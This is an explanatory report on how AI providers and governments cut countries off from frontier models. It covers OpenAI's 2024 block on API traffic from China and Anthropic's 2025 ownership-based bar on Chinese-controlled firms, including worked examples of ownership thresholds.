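# Denying countries access to frontier AI models

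## How a company or a government cuts a country off from a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the few companies that make them are in the United States and China. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). People in most countries use these models, but hardly any of those people have a copy. They send text over the internet to computers that the company runs or rents, and those computers send back an answer. Denying a country access usually means refusing those requests.

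A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most advanced models private and control the infrastructure, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes. A company that makes a model and serves it to customers this way is a provider. Its customers use a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and get answers.

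### The path of a request

A provider's supported-countries list names the places where it allows people to use its service. Suppose a small software firm in Addis Ababa wants to build an American model into its product. The firm is allowed to sign up for Google's Gemini API, because Google's list includes Ethiopia, but not for Anthropic's service, because Ethiopia was missing from *Where can I access Claude?* as of April 2026.

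The bank card a customer pays with can reveal their country even when nothing else on the account does. OpenAI warns in its help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from outside its supported countries.

After sign-up, the provider can still check each request from the firm's software by estimating its country of origin from its network address. This check is crude. OpenAI tells travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and advises them to clear their browser's cookies if the error persists after they return home.

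OpenAI's warning also covers customers who offer access from an unsupported country, so developers are answerable for their own users. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one developer's case from 2024. OpenAI warned the developer about traffic from unsupported regions, but the developer had several API keys (the codes that identify a project to the API) and could not tell which one the traffic was using. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support team said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. It made up about 5 percent of the total and appeared to come from a small program running on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic around the world. A network address identifies the last machine to pass a request along, which can be far from the person who typed it.

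A provider that wants better evidence can ask customers for documents. For some products and models, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government ID from a supported country, company documents that OpenAI may check against business and tax registers, or both. Anthropic runs a similar procedure through a contractor, Persona, for what its *Identity verification on Claude* describes as "a few use cases", and accepts IDs from most countries. Anthropic also asks businesses for a registration number. A provider can use that number to look up the firm and begin to work out who owns it, which a network address or passport would not reveal.

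The firm could also buy access from a cloud company instead of the provider. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and resell access to other companies' models. Microsoft's instructions from December 2025 required Claude customers to have a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models, so Anthropic's country restrictions also applied to purchases through Microsoft. Amazon requires a valid payment method. It also has most first-time users of Anthropic's models fill in a form about their company and intended use, though AWS's *Request access to models* mentions one technical route that skips the form. Amazon grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so it turns away very few people, but it leaves a record that somebody can check later.

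If nothing has stopped the request by now, a machine that holds the model's weights computes an answer and sends it back to Addis Ababa.

Cloud companies can vet a customer who rents a large block of chips to train a model, because that customer is big, identifiable and around for a while. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that requests to a finished model are harder to police because they are small, extremely numerous and often generated by software. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling use at this stage and found commercial technology already in production for fifteen, but only where the company running the model cooperated and the user had low or moderate capability. Country blocks probably have the same limits, so they are more likely to stop a firm in Addis Ababa than a foreign intelligence service.

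### Hosted models and published weights

When a provider stops serving a hosted model, the customer has no copy of it to run, so the next request fails. On AWS, for example, a new customer who lacks one of the requirements for access may be able to send requests for up to fifteen minutes while the system sets up the subscription, but after that they return an error. Carrying out a decision to cut off a country takes hours, though a board or a ministry may argue for weeks before making it.

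An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. In defining the term, Gomes (2026) emphasizes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that downloaders can run the model locally, adapt it and put it into service without continuing to depend on a provider. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published several generations of such models under the name Llama. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model. For people who can no longer find an older version, Llama 3.1 70B, among the downloads, the FAQ points to a successor. Meta can retire a model from its own site in this way, but copies that people have already downloaded run as before.

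Running a copy still takes hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model that Meta published in August 2026, needs one high-end data-centre chip at full precision. Compressed versions run on less. Larger models need many chips, and many countries have few. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered the graphics processors that AI work relies on. A country that loses a hosted model can therefore switch to an open-weight one if it has somewhere to run it, though generally not to the same model, since the three American providers above do not publish their best models.

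### Who decides

Any one of four parties can, on its own, block a request that a user in Addis Ababa sends to a model: the provider, a cloud company that resells the model, the provider's government, or Ethiopia's government.

Usually the provider decides which countries to cut off, by editing its list of supported countries or its terms of service, but a reseller may decide differently. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reported that when OpenAI moved to block API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible customers there through its Azure cloud, using data centres outside the country. Microsoft also kept the service available in Hong Kong. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access* quoted the company as saying, "As an independent company, OpenAI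 makes its own decisions." Resellers do not always have this choice. When Azure carried Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, Microsoft told customers that access was "solely at Anthropic's discretion".

The provider's government can overrule both companies. The US government usually does this through export controls, laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or places. Government pressure can affect particular models without affecting the rest of a company's business. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's newest models were stuck in an access dispute with the US government while Microsoft was putting Claude on general sale to business customers, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

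The user's own government can forbid a foreign service or set conditions for selling it. Some months after OpenAI's block, Microsoft closed the Azure accounts that individuals in mainland China had used to reach OpenAI's models, but kept its business customers. In *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, Feng attributes the change to Chinese regulatory requirements and says Azure had been the only legitimate route for these individuals.

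### Where the line falls

A company or government that cuts off a country has to define who counts as part of it. Rules in use or under discussion go by location, nationality or ownership, or they name particular organisations. The choice can determine whether, for example, a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company with a Chinese parent has access.

A rule based on location gives her access because her requests come from Germany. This rule is the cheapest to apply and the easiest to evade. It also blocks a French student spending a year in Shanghai.

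A rule based on nationality keeps her out wherever she lives, but the provider needs to see her papers to apply it. US export law has such a rule, the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a visiting Indian engineer, the law counts that as an export to India. OpenAI's identity check, by contrast, requires an ID from a supported country but accepts a residence permit, so her German permit should be enough.

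Under an ownership rule, a user's access depends on who owns their employer, regardless of the user's nationality. Anthropic's 2025 rule bars firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, even if all of a firm's staff and servers are in Germany. To enforce the rule, the provider has to trace shareholdings, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

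Finally, a government or a provider can list the organisations to refuse, or the only ones to admit. For example, Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview, and Microsoft told customers that defensive cybersecurity work had priority. An admission list shuts out most of the world from the start, including allies.

### Why a country is missing from a list

Google and Anthropic publish their lists of supported countries without giving reasons, so outsiders have to infer why a country is missing. Google's list for the Gemini API omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. Broad US sanctions are enough to explain the omission of Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

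With China and Russia, security is the more likely motive. Providers worry about hostile use, and about competitors who train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation). In 2024 OpenAI reported that state-backed groups from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models for covert propaganda. The Decoder linked the tighter blocking that July to this kind of misuse. But Israel was not among the countries The Decoder expected the block to affect, so misuse alone does not get a country blocked. China also has licensing rules for AI services offered to its public, so even a willing provider would find it hard to serve the country lawfully.

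Some exclusions depend on the company. Venezuela, Ethiopia and Libya are on Google's list of supported countries but not on Anthropic's. Both companies are subject to the same US law, so the law cannot explain the difference. Google suggests that developers in unlisted places try Gemini through its cloud service, Vertex AI, so being unlisted does not always rule out access. Some exclusions are also temporary. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reported that Anthropic left out Canada when it opened Claude to 95 countries in 2023, and that Google's chatbot at the time, Bard, was unavailable there too. Canadians could already use ChatGPT. Canada is now on both companies' lists.

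A dispute over regulation can also keep a model out of a friendly market. The standard example is Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025 under terms that partly exclude the European Union. Under the model's acceptable use policy, a copy of which is in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta withholds the licence for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to people who only use a product that contains the model.

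Meta's FAQ, which traces the same restriction back to Llama 3.2, explains who may still use the model. An American company may have developers in its EU office build on the model and may sell the result across the EU. An EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use the model for that job but not for a private project. A non-EU subsidiary of a European group may also use it, as long as the group's EU companies take no part in development or distribution. European firms and independent developers lose out, while European consumers can still use products that others build with the model.

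Meta had no technical way to enforce this. A developer in Lyon who downloaded the weights anyway would breach the licence, but the model would still run. Meta did not give a reason for the restriction in either the clause or the FAQ. Observers usually link it to Meta's disputes with the EU over data protection and AI rules, which is plausible, since neither sanctions nor national security would explain it. Meta has since released at least one multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, without the restriction. Hugging Face reported that it came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no regional exclusions.

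### The main cases

- **July 2024:** OpenAI starts to block API traffic from China and other unsupported places.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic bars firms with majority owners from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the firms operate.
- **June 2026:** A US government order takes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide.
- **Later in 2026:** Selected US allies and approved organisations get access to restricted models.
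- **From 2023 on:** China controls the use of foreign models at home and, in time, access to its own.

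## OpenAI's block on API traffic from China, July 2024

When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in July 2024, it was enforcing an existing rule. Its terms of use from March 2023 let customers use its services "only in geographies currently supported by OpenAI", and it has never offered its services in China. ChatGPT was unavailable there from its launch in November 2022, as Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) notes. The Chinese government also blocked the app.

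Chinese developers used the API anyway. They usually sent their requests through a proxy, a server in a supported country that forwarded them, so OpenAI saw the proxy's address instead of theirs. An industry insider told Chen, in *Tech war*, that a number of Chinese start-ups built apps on OpenAI's models and that OpenAI earned money from them. Other companies ran proxies abroad and sold services based on OpenAI's models to third parties. *OpenAI warns Chinese*, from heise online, attributes this to Chinese models not yet being as good.

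OpenAI enforced its rule to some extent. In April 2023, some Chinese users reported that OpenAI had banned their ChatGPT accounts, and shares in Chinese companies that investors associated with ChatGPT fell. OpenAI also refused requests when it detected a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. But enforcement was light, according to The Batch's *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, which cites the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

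### The emails of June 2024

On the evening of 24 June 2024, organisations began receiving emails from OpenAI warning that its data showed API traffic from them coming from an unsupported region. OpenAI said it would block such traffic from 9 July, and that organisations would have to use the API from a supported country to keep their access. Futu (2024), the news service of a Hong Kong broker, quotes the email.

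The quoted text does not mention any country. In the forum thread *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, the developer with the Cloudflare program mentioned earlier complained that OpenAI's support team seemed to be avoiding the subject of China. By then the developer had restricted the app to supported regions, but support would not confirm that this had solved the problem. Another developer in the thread had paid for a server in Hong Kong until the end of 2025 and asked whether there was any way to keep using it.

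OpenAI blocked traffic based on where it came from, and the email did not mention who owned the organisation. A Chinese company could therefore comply by moving the work to an office in Singapore. It could also keep using a proxy and hope that OpenAI would not notice. A digest on Caixin Global's page mentions Chinese developers with overseas servers who had seen no immediate effect, but that was two weeks before the deadline, so it is weak evidence of how well the block worked.

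The block took effect on Tuesday 9 July, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported.

### Which places lost access

The rule applied to every place missing from OpenAI's list, though most of the coverage was about China. Besides mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, these places included Russia and the parts of Ukraine it occupies, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. heise online did not know whether OpenAI had sent warnings to users in any of the other countries.

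Reports differ on how many countries OpenAI supported at the time. Futu counted 161 countries and regions, and Chen wrote "over 160". A day or two later, Global Times' *Observers warn of risks of further 'de-coupling' following OpenAI suspending service* (2024) and the South China Morning Post both gave 188. OpenAI's help site also listed 188 in mid-2026, so the higher figure is probably right for June 2024, and 161 may come from an older version of the list. The match is not proof, because OpenAI could have added some countries and dropped others in the meantime.

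### What is known about the motive

OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block. Its spokeswoman said only that the company was taking "additional steps" to block API traffic from regions it did not support, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear. GZERO Media noted that neither the American nor the Chinese government had forced the move, and guessed that it was "likely prophylactic".

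Several commentators connected the block with a draft US Treasury rule that would ban some American investments in Chinese AI and other technology, and require investors to report others. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dates the draft to 22 June, two days before the emails.

I think the timing is only weak evidence that the Treasury's draft rule prompted the block. The draft covered investment, not sales of API access, and it was not yet binding. OpenAI's support team also told the developer on the forum that the Chinese traffic dated from before 2 June, so the company may well have been preparing the block before the Treasury published anything. OpenAI could still have anticipated the rule, because Bloomberg noted that the restrictions had been in preparation for more than a year.

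Other US plans were closer to OpenAI's block. PYMNTS noted that in January 2024 the Biden administration had proposed that cloud companies identify and investigate foreign customers who develop AI on their platforms. The Batch reported that the Commerce Department was planning to restrict China's access to the most advanced American models. OpenAI might well have tightened its controls because it expected such rules, but none of these outlets cites a document or an official connecting the plans with its decision.

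Misuse is another possible reason for the block. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had identified five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which used AI services for tasks such as debugging code and writing phishing messages, according to The Decoder. OpenAI published reports on covert propaganda in May. This explanation fits the list of blocked countries better than the Treasury rule does, since the rule concerned only China. But the two companies had dealt with the hackers by deleting their accounts, which did not require blocking whole countries, and Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models in China.

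OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its business. Zhu Rongsheng, a security expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Global Times that the company might be guarding its competitiveness, though he also thought Washington's rivalry with China was influencing companies' decisions. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In 2026 it publicly complained that Chinese companies were doing this, but the later complaint does not establish that this concern motivated the 2024 block.

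### The race for OpenAI's customers

Chinese AI companies were advertising to the affected developers by 25 June, the day after the first emails. Global Times cites reports of about ten companies offering services to help developers switch from OpenAI. Many gave away tokens, the short pieces of text that providers use to measure usage.

| Company | Offer to OpenAI's API users |
|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 150 million free tokens (50 million for its GLM-4 model, 100 million for a cheaper version) and training courses |
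| Baidu | 50 million free tokens for its Ernie model, further tokens to match the customer's OpenAI credits, and unlimited use of older models |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million free tokens for Qwen-plus |
| MiniMax | A "zero-cost nanny-style relocation plan" with an interface adapted to OpenAI's |
| Moonshot AI | An API compatible with OpenAI's, with a promise that moving could take five minutes |

Moonshot's figure of five minutes was plausible for changing the code. If a rival's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, a developer can keep most of the existing code and change the web address, the key and the model name. Checking that the new model works as well as the old one takes longer.

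Microsoft also sought OpenAI's customers in China. It posted a guide on the Chinese messaging service WeChat to moving from OpenAI's API to the equivalent service from 21Vianet, its partner in China, according to The Batch. Developers OpenAI was blocking could therefore keep using its models as Microsoft customers.

### The Azure route

Microsoft could do this because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on selling the GPT models in China, as Ford and Hawkins explain in their June 2026 Bloomberg report, *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. Microsoft keeps the models in data centres outside China, for example in Singapore, because of fears that they could be stolen.

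The route stayed open to businesses, and some of China's largest technology companies used it. According to Ford and Hawkins, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers. All four companies train their own models. Microsoft runs automated checks to stop customers from using its models to build competing ones, but people familiar with the process said the company did not monitor customers in China more closely than others.

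In November 2026, more than two years after OpenAI's block, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend roughly another $500 million, mainly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months about distillation by Chinese firms, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), though The Information did not accuse ByteDance of it. On the day of The Information's report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) asked Microsoft for a briefing. In the committee's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, objected that a company with crucial Pentagon contracts should not be supplying ByteDance.

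### Did the block help Chinese rivals?

Many people predicted that the block would help Chinese AI companies. Observers told Global Times that these companies would gain market share in the short term, and Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the Chinese software company 360 Security Technology, expected China's own models to develop faster. GZERO Media also saw an opportunity for domestic firms. The prediction is reasonable, since a developer who loses one supplier has to find another or give up, but these people made it within days of the emails or of the block itself, before there were any results. The free tokens show that Chinese companies saw an opportunity, but not how many developers moved or how many stayed once they had to pay.

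The best available figures are for Microsoft. Judson Althoff, then its chief commercial officer, told staff in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue in China had about tripled in the year to June 2025, almost exactly the first year of the block, after growing 400 percent the year before. Taken literally, this means that $100 of revenue in the year to June 2023 became $500 the next year and about $1,500 the year after. Percentage growth slowed in the last of those years, but the dollar increase was more than double the previous year's.

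Some of that money probably came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI directly, but the figures don't show how much. They cover all of Azure's AI sales in China, and Althoff was addressing a sales meeting. Ford and Hawkins also report that much of the Chinese companies' spending supported their expansion abroad. Still, the figures show that large companies could keep buying American models and bought a lot more, which counts against the strong claim that the block pushed Chinese industry as a whole onto Chinese models.

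Small developers are the more likely source of new customers for Zhipu or Alibaba, especially after Microsoft closed its individual accounts in mainland China later in 2024. But other causes could explain a rise in sales to them. Chinese models were cheaper and improving quickly, and Alibaba's Qwen2 already topped a well-known ranking of open-weight models before the block began. Chinese licensing rules also gave anyone building an app for the Chinese public a reason to choose a domestic model, regardless of the block.

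Settling the matter would require monthly API sales at the Chinese companies before and after 9 July 2024, with separate figures for customers who came through the relocation offers. Knowing how many of those customers were still paying six months later would also help. Even better would be a comparison between small developers, who lost access, and large companies, which could still use Azure. If both groups moved to Chinese models at the same rate, the block probably made little difference. Zhou's prediction is harder to test, because it requires showing that the extra revenue paid for research the companies would not have done otherwise.

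### OpenAI's policy now

OpenAI's rule on countries has changed little. As of December 2026, it still threatens to block accounts used from unsupported countries. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places, but in mid-2026 its list of places where the API is supported still omitted mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

OpenAI does not refuse companies solely because they are Chinese-owned. In July 2026 it confirmed to the Financial Times that it was supplying Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, and that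 nationality alone should not decide access. Anthropic refuses to serve such subsidiaries under its majority-ownership rule.

The word "some" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Neither The Next Web nor Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* gives any criteria OpenAI uses to choose these companies. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's access later. In June 2026, it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported them to the US government.

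A Chinese company's access to OpenAI's models depends a good deal on its size and where it has offices. Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore can buy from OpenAI, and ByteDance in Beijing can buy from Microsoft. A two-person start-up in Chengdu cannot buy from OpenAI and would probably not qualify with Microsoft, which sells AI models in China only to established companies. Customers who get access carry the legal risk. OpenAI's business terms, as captured by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas in August 2026, make the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with trade laws, including sanctions.

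## Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies, September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would consider who owned a customer as well as where the customer was located. A Chinese company with an office in Singapore could pass any check based on location alone.

Anthropic already refused companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But it complained that some groups from those countries still got access, for example through subsidiaries abroad, as TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports. The Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that helped their parent companies get around US controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The new rule took effect immediately. It also covered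 customers who bought Claude through a cloud company, so large Chinese firms could not lawfully get Claude that way, whereas Azure had kept OpenAI's models on sale to them.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years of experience at international firms in China, told the news agency AFP that no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed a block a year earlier. Anthropic's ban was new in restricting companies based on who owned them.

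### The test, with numbers

In its statement, Anthropic excluded organisations, wherever they operate, "whose ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where it does not permit its products. The threshold was more than 50 percent ownership, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

The word "headquartered" matters because many Chinese groups are registered elsewhere. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou and Shenzhen, so a rule based only on where a parent is registered would not cover either.

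Under the bar, a software firm in Singapore, where Anthropic sells Claude, would lose access to Claude if a company headquartered in Shenzhen owned 60 percent of it and its Singaporean founders owned the rest.

If the Shenzhen company owns 45 percent and the founders 55 percent, the firm is under the threshold and keeps its access. However, the Shenzhen company may still run the firm, for example because a shareholders' agreement lets it appoint most of the directors. If the other shares were instead scattered among small investors, and the holders of only 80 percent of all shares voted, the Shenzhen company would have 56 percent of the votes cast. In either case, Anthropic's principle would exclude the firm but its threshold would not, and the 2025 wording does not settle which should prevail.

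If the Shenzhen company instead owns 60 percent of a Dublin holding company, which owns 60 percent of the Singapore firm, the result depends on how ownership is counted. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 percent, well under the threshold. Checking each link separately puts the firm over the threshold, because each company owns a majority of the next. Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" fits either method, but the second is more likely because Anthropic's stated concern is control. Under that method, the firm loses access.

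The US Treasury has answered the same questions for its sanctions. Its 50 percent rule, in its current form since August 2014, extends the freeze on a sanctioned person's property to any company in which sanctioned persons together own 50 percent or more, even if that company is not on the Treasury's list. The Treasury applies this test at each link in a chain of ownership. The table applies both rules to the Singapore firm, and the Treasury column assumes that the Chinese owners are under such sanctions.

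| Chinese stake in the Singapore firm | Anthropic's 2025 threshold | Treasury's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No access | Frozen |
| Exactly 50% | Access | Frozen |
| 45% | Access, unless control counts separately | Not frozen |
| Two unrelated companies with 30% each | Probably no access | Frozen |
| 60% of a Dublin company that owns 60% | 36% by multiplying, a majority link by link | Frozen |
| 45% directly, plus 40% of a Dublin company that owns the other 55% | 67% by multiplying, 45% link by link | Not frozen |

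The last row shows that multiplying can be the stricter method. The Dublin company's 55 percent stake adds 22 points if Anthropic multiplies, but nothing if it goes link by link, because the Shenzhen company does not own a majority of the Dublin company.

The Treasury's rule also differs from Anthropic's in starting from a list of names, each chosen for a stated reason. Anthropic's starts from every company headquartered in China, whatever its business. A company on the Treasury's list can petition for removal or sue in federal court, and the Treasury can license exceptions. But the Treasury's rule has much harsher consequences, since it freezes assets and exposes anyone in the US who deals with the company to penalties, while a company that fails Anthropic's test loses a supplier.

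### The wording in 2026

By November 2026 the policy was broader. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it applied to any entity that was majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region. Control was now enough by itself, so the firm with a 45 percent Chinese stake would lose access if the Shenzhen company appointed most of its directors. The policy also covered individual owners. The 2025 threshold mentioned only companies, so it would not have applied to a Singapore firm whose main shareholder lived in Shanghai.

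The outcome is less clear if that shareholder is a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore. EconoTimes refers to people "there", meaning in the unsupported region, which would exclude her. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) refers to people "from" unsupported regions, which might include her. Both are paraphrases, so the difference may be accidental.

Russian media reported the policy that took effect on 12 November as a new ban on Russian companies. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Meduza found that the supported-regions page was identical in May and November 2026, which is good evidence that the regional restrictions did not change in November. But Anthropic could have extended them to cover control and individual owners between September 2025 and May 2026, a period the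 comparison does not cover.

According to Meduza's summary, the policy also covers employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even those who work elsewhere. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the employees' citizenship makes no difference and that the policy extends to models bought from cloud platforms and resellers. A Frenchwoman in Paris who works for a Moscow bank therefore has no access through the bank. The summaries are less clear about whether she may keep a private account.

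Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the supported-regions policy part of the contract and require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A customer that thinks Anthropic is wrong about who owns it must first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days. After that, it can go to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. A dispute over how to calculate indirect ownership, such as whether to multiply one 60 percent stake by another, would therefore probably never produce a public ruling that other firms could rely on.

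### Anthropic's reasons

**Legal compulsion.** Anthropic argues that companies controlled by authoritarian governments may have to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Chinese law supports this premise. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work, and a parent company in Beijing can pass a demand on to a subsidiary it controls in Singapore.

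But a Claude customer has fairly little to hand over, because the weights stay with Anthropic. The customer holds its own prompts, Claude's answers and its account login. An intelligence agency that compelled a subsidiary to cooperate would gain the use of its account, plus any personal or business data the subsidiary had processed with Claude. That data would be in the same danger if the subsidiary had used a Chinese model or no AI at all. The subsidiary's own customers therefore have reason to worry about compulsion, while Anthropic has reason to worry mainly about what an agency would do with the account.

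Anthropic warned that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services", according to RTÉ. Semafor supports this with a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the Chinese army adopt advanced technology, for purposes from designing underwater drones to making decisions in combat. The report makes the worry plausible, but it concerns Chinese companies in general and does not show that a foreign subsidiary passed anything made with Claude to the army.

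There is a better-documented case of Chinese state-linked misuse, but the ownership rule is poorly suited to stopping it. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the filing that Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In September 2025, the month of the new rule, Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. The attribution is Anthropic's own, but even if it is right, hackers who disguise their identity are unlikely to disclose their real owners, so Anthropic has to detect them by monitoring how they use the model.

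A Chinese AI company with access through a subsidiary could train its own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's terms already forbid every customer to use the service to train competing models, but the ownership rule may still help a good deal in practice. Distillation can look like ordinary heavy use, and it is easier to refuse a rival's subsidiary at the outset than to prove later what it did with the answers. The rule applies equally to all Chinese-owned subsidiaries, though this reason for it is strong for those of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which train large models, and weak for those of a shipping line. The rule also does little against a company that distils through relay services, which are unofficial resellers that pass on requests under other people's accounts.

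Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled American ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The ownership rule is consistent with that position. Denying a Chinese company the chips to train a frontier model achieves little if it can buy access to a finished one through Singapore, and a company that lobbies for chip controls would look inconsistent if it sold that access.

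A consistent rule may still be ineffective. In 2025, The Decoder doubted that the rule would have much effect in China before models trained on the banned chips pulled well ahead of those trained on Chinese hardware. It expected Chinese companies to rely on their own models until then. Events in 2026 count somewhat against this. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around the restrictions. Both companies have their own large models and would not have gone to that trouble if those models had served them equally well.

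### Majority ownership and state control

The 50 percent threshold is a loose measure of the Chinese state's influence over a company. When Anthropic announced the rule, the private Chinese carmaker Geely owned about 79 percent of Sweden's Volvo Cars, so the threshold alone would deny Volvo access. It would not deny access to the Italian tyre maker Pirelli, although Pirelli's largest shareholder, with about 37 percent, was Sinochem, which the Chinese state owns.

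Anthropic could fairly reply that Geely can replace Volvo's board, whereas Sinochem cannot replace Pirelli's, and the Italian government has also limited Sinochem's influence there. A majority stake is a decent measure of whether a parent can give a subsidiary orders, but it doesn't measure whether Beijing would give orders to the parent. State influence over private Chinese companies also doesn't depend much on shares. In 2021, a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that came with a board seat.

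The 2026 wording adds control to the test, which covers some minority stakes but makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic can often check a shareholding in a company register, but the right to appoint directors may be in a private agreement that outsiders cannot see. Customers, meanwhile, cannot tell how much influence Anthropic would count as control, so they may not know whether the rule covers them.

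The rule does not apply to Chinese citizens who work for foreign-owned firms. A researcher from Wuhan at a British pharmaceutical company may use Claude at work, while a Singaporean engineer at the firm with the 60 percent Chinese parent may not. China's intelligence law covers citizens as well as organisations, so the rule would also apply to the researcher if legal compulsion were the only reason for it. Anthropic had good reasons not to go that far. A parent company can direct everything its subsidiary does, but an individual employee usually controls very little. Excluding people by nationality would also punish many of them for a law they did not choose, and it could be unlawful in many countries.

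### The cost, and who else has followed

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and conceded that some of the business would go to competitors. The same week, Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion. A loss of $200 million a year would be about 4 percent of that, but the reports do not give the period covered by the executive's estimate.

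Cook expected a modest commercial effect, because US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and the relevant groups were choosing Chinese technology anyway. If he was right about their choices, Anthropic should have had little revenue from them to lose. The executive, unlike Cook, knew the accounts, so Chinese-owned customers were probably buying more than Cook supposed. But the executive was also speaking for Anthropic and had a reason to give a high figure, since it made the company's sacrifice look more impressive.

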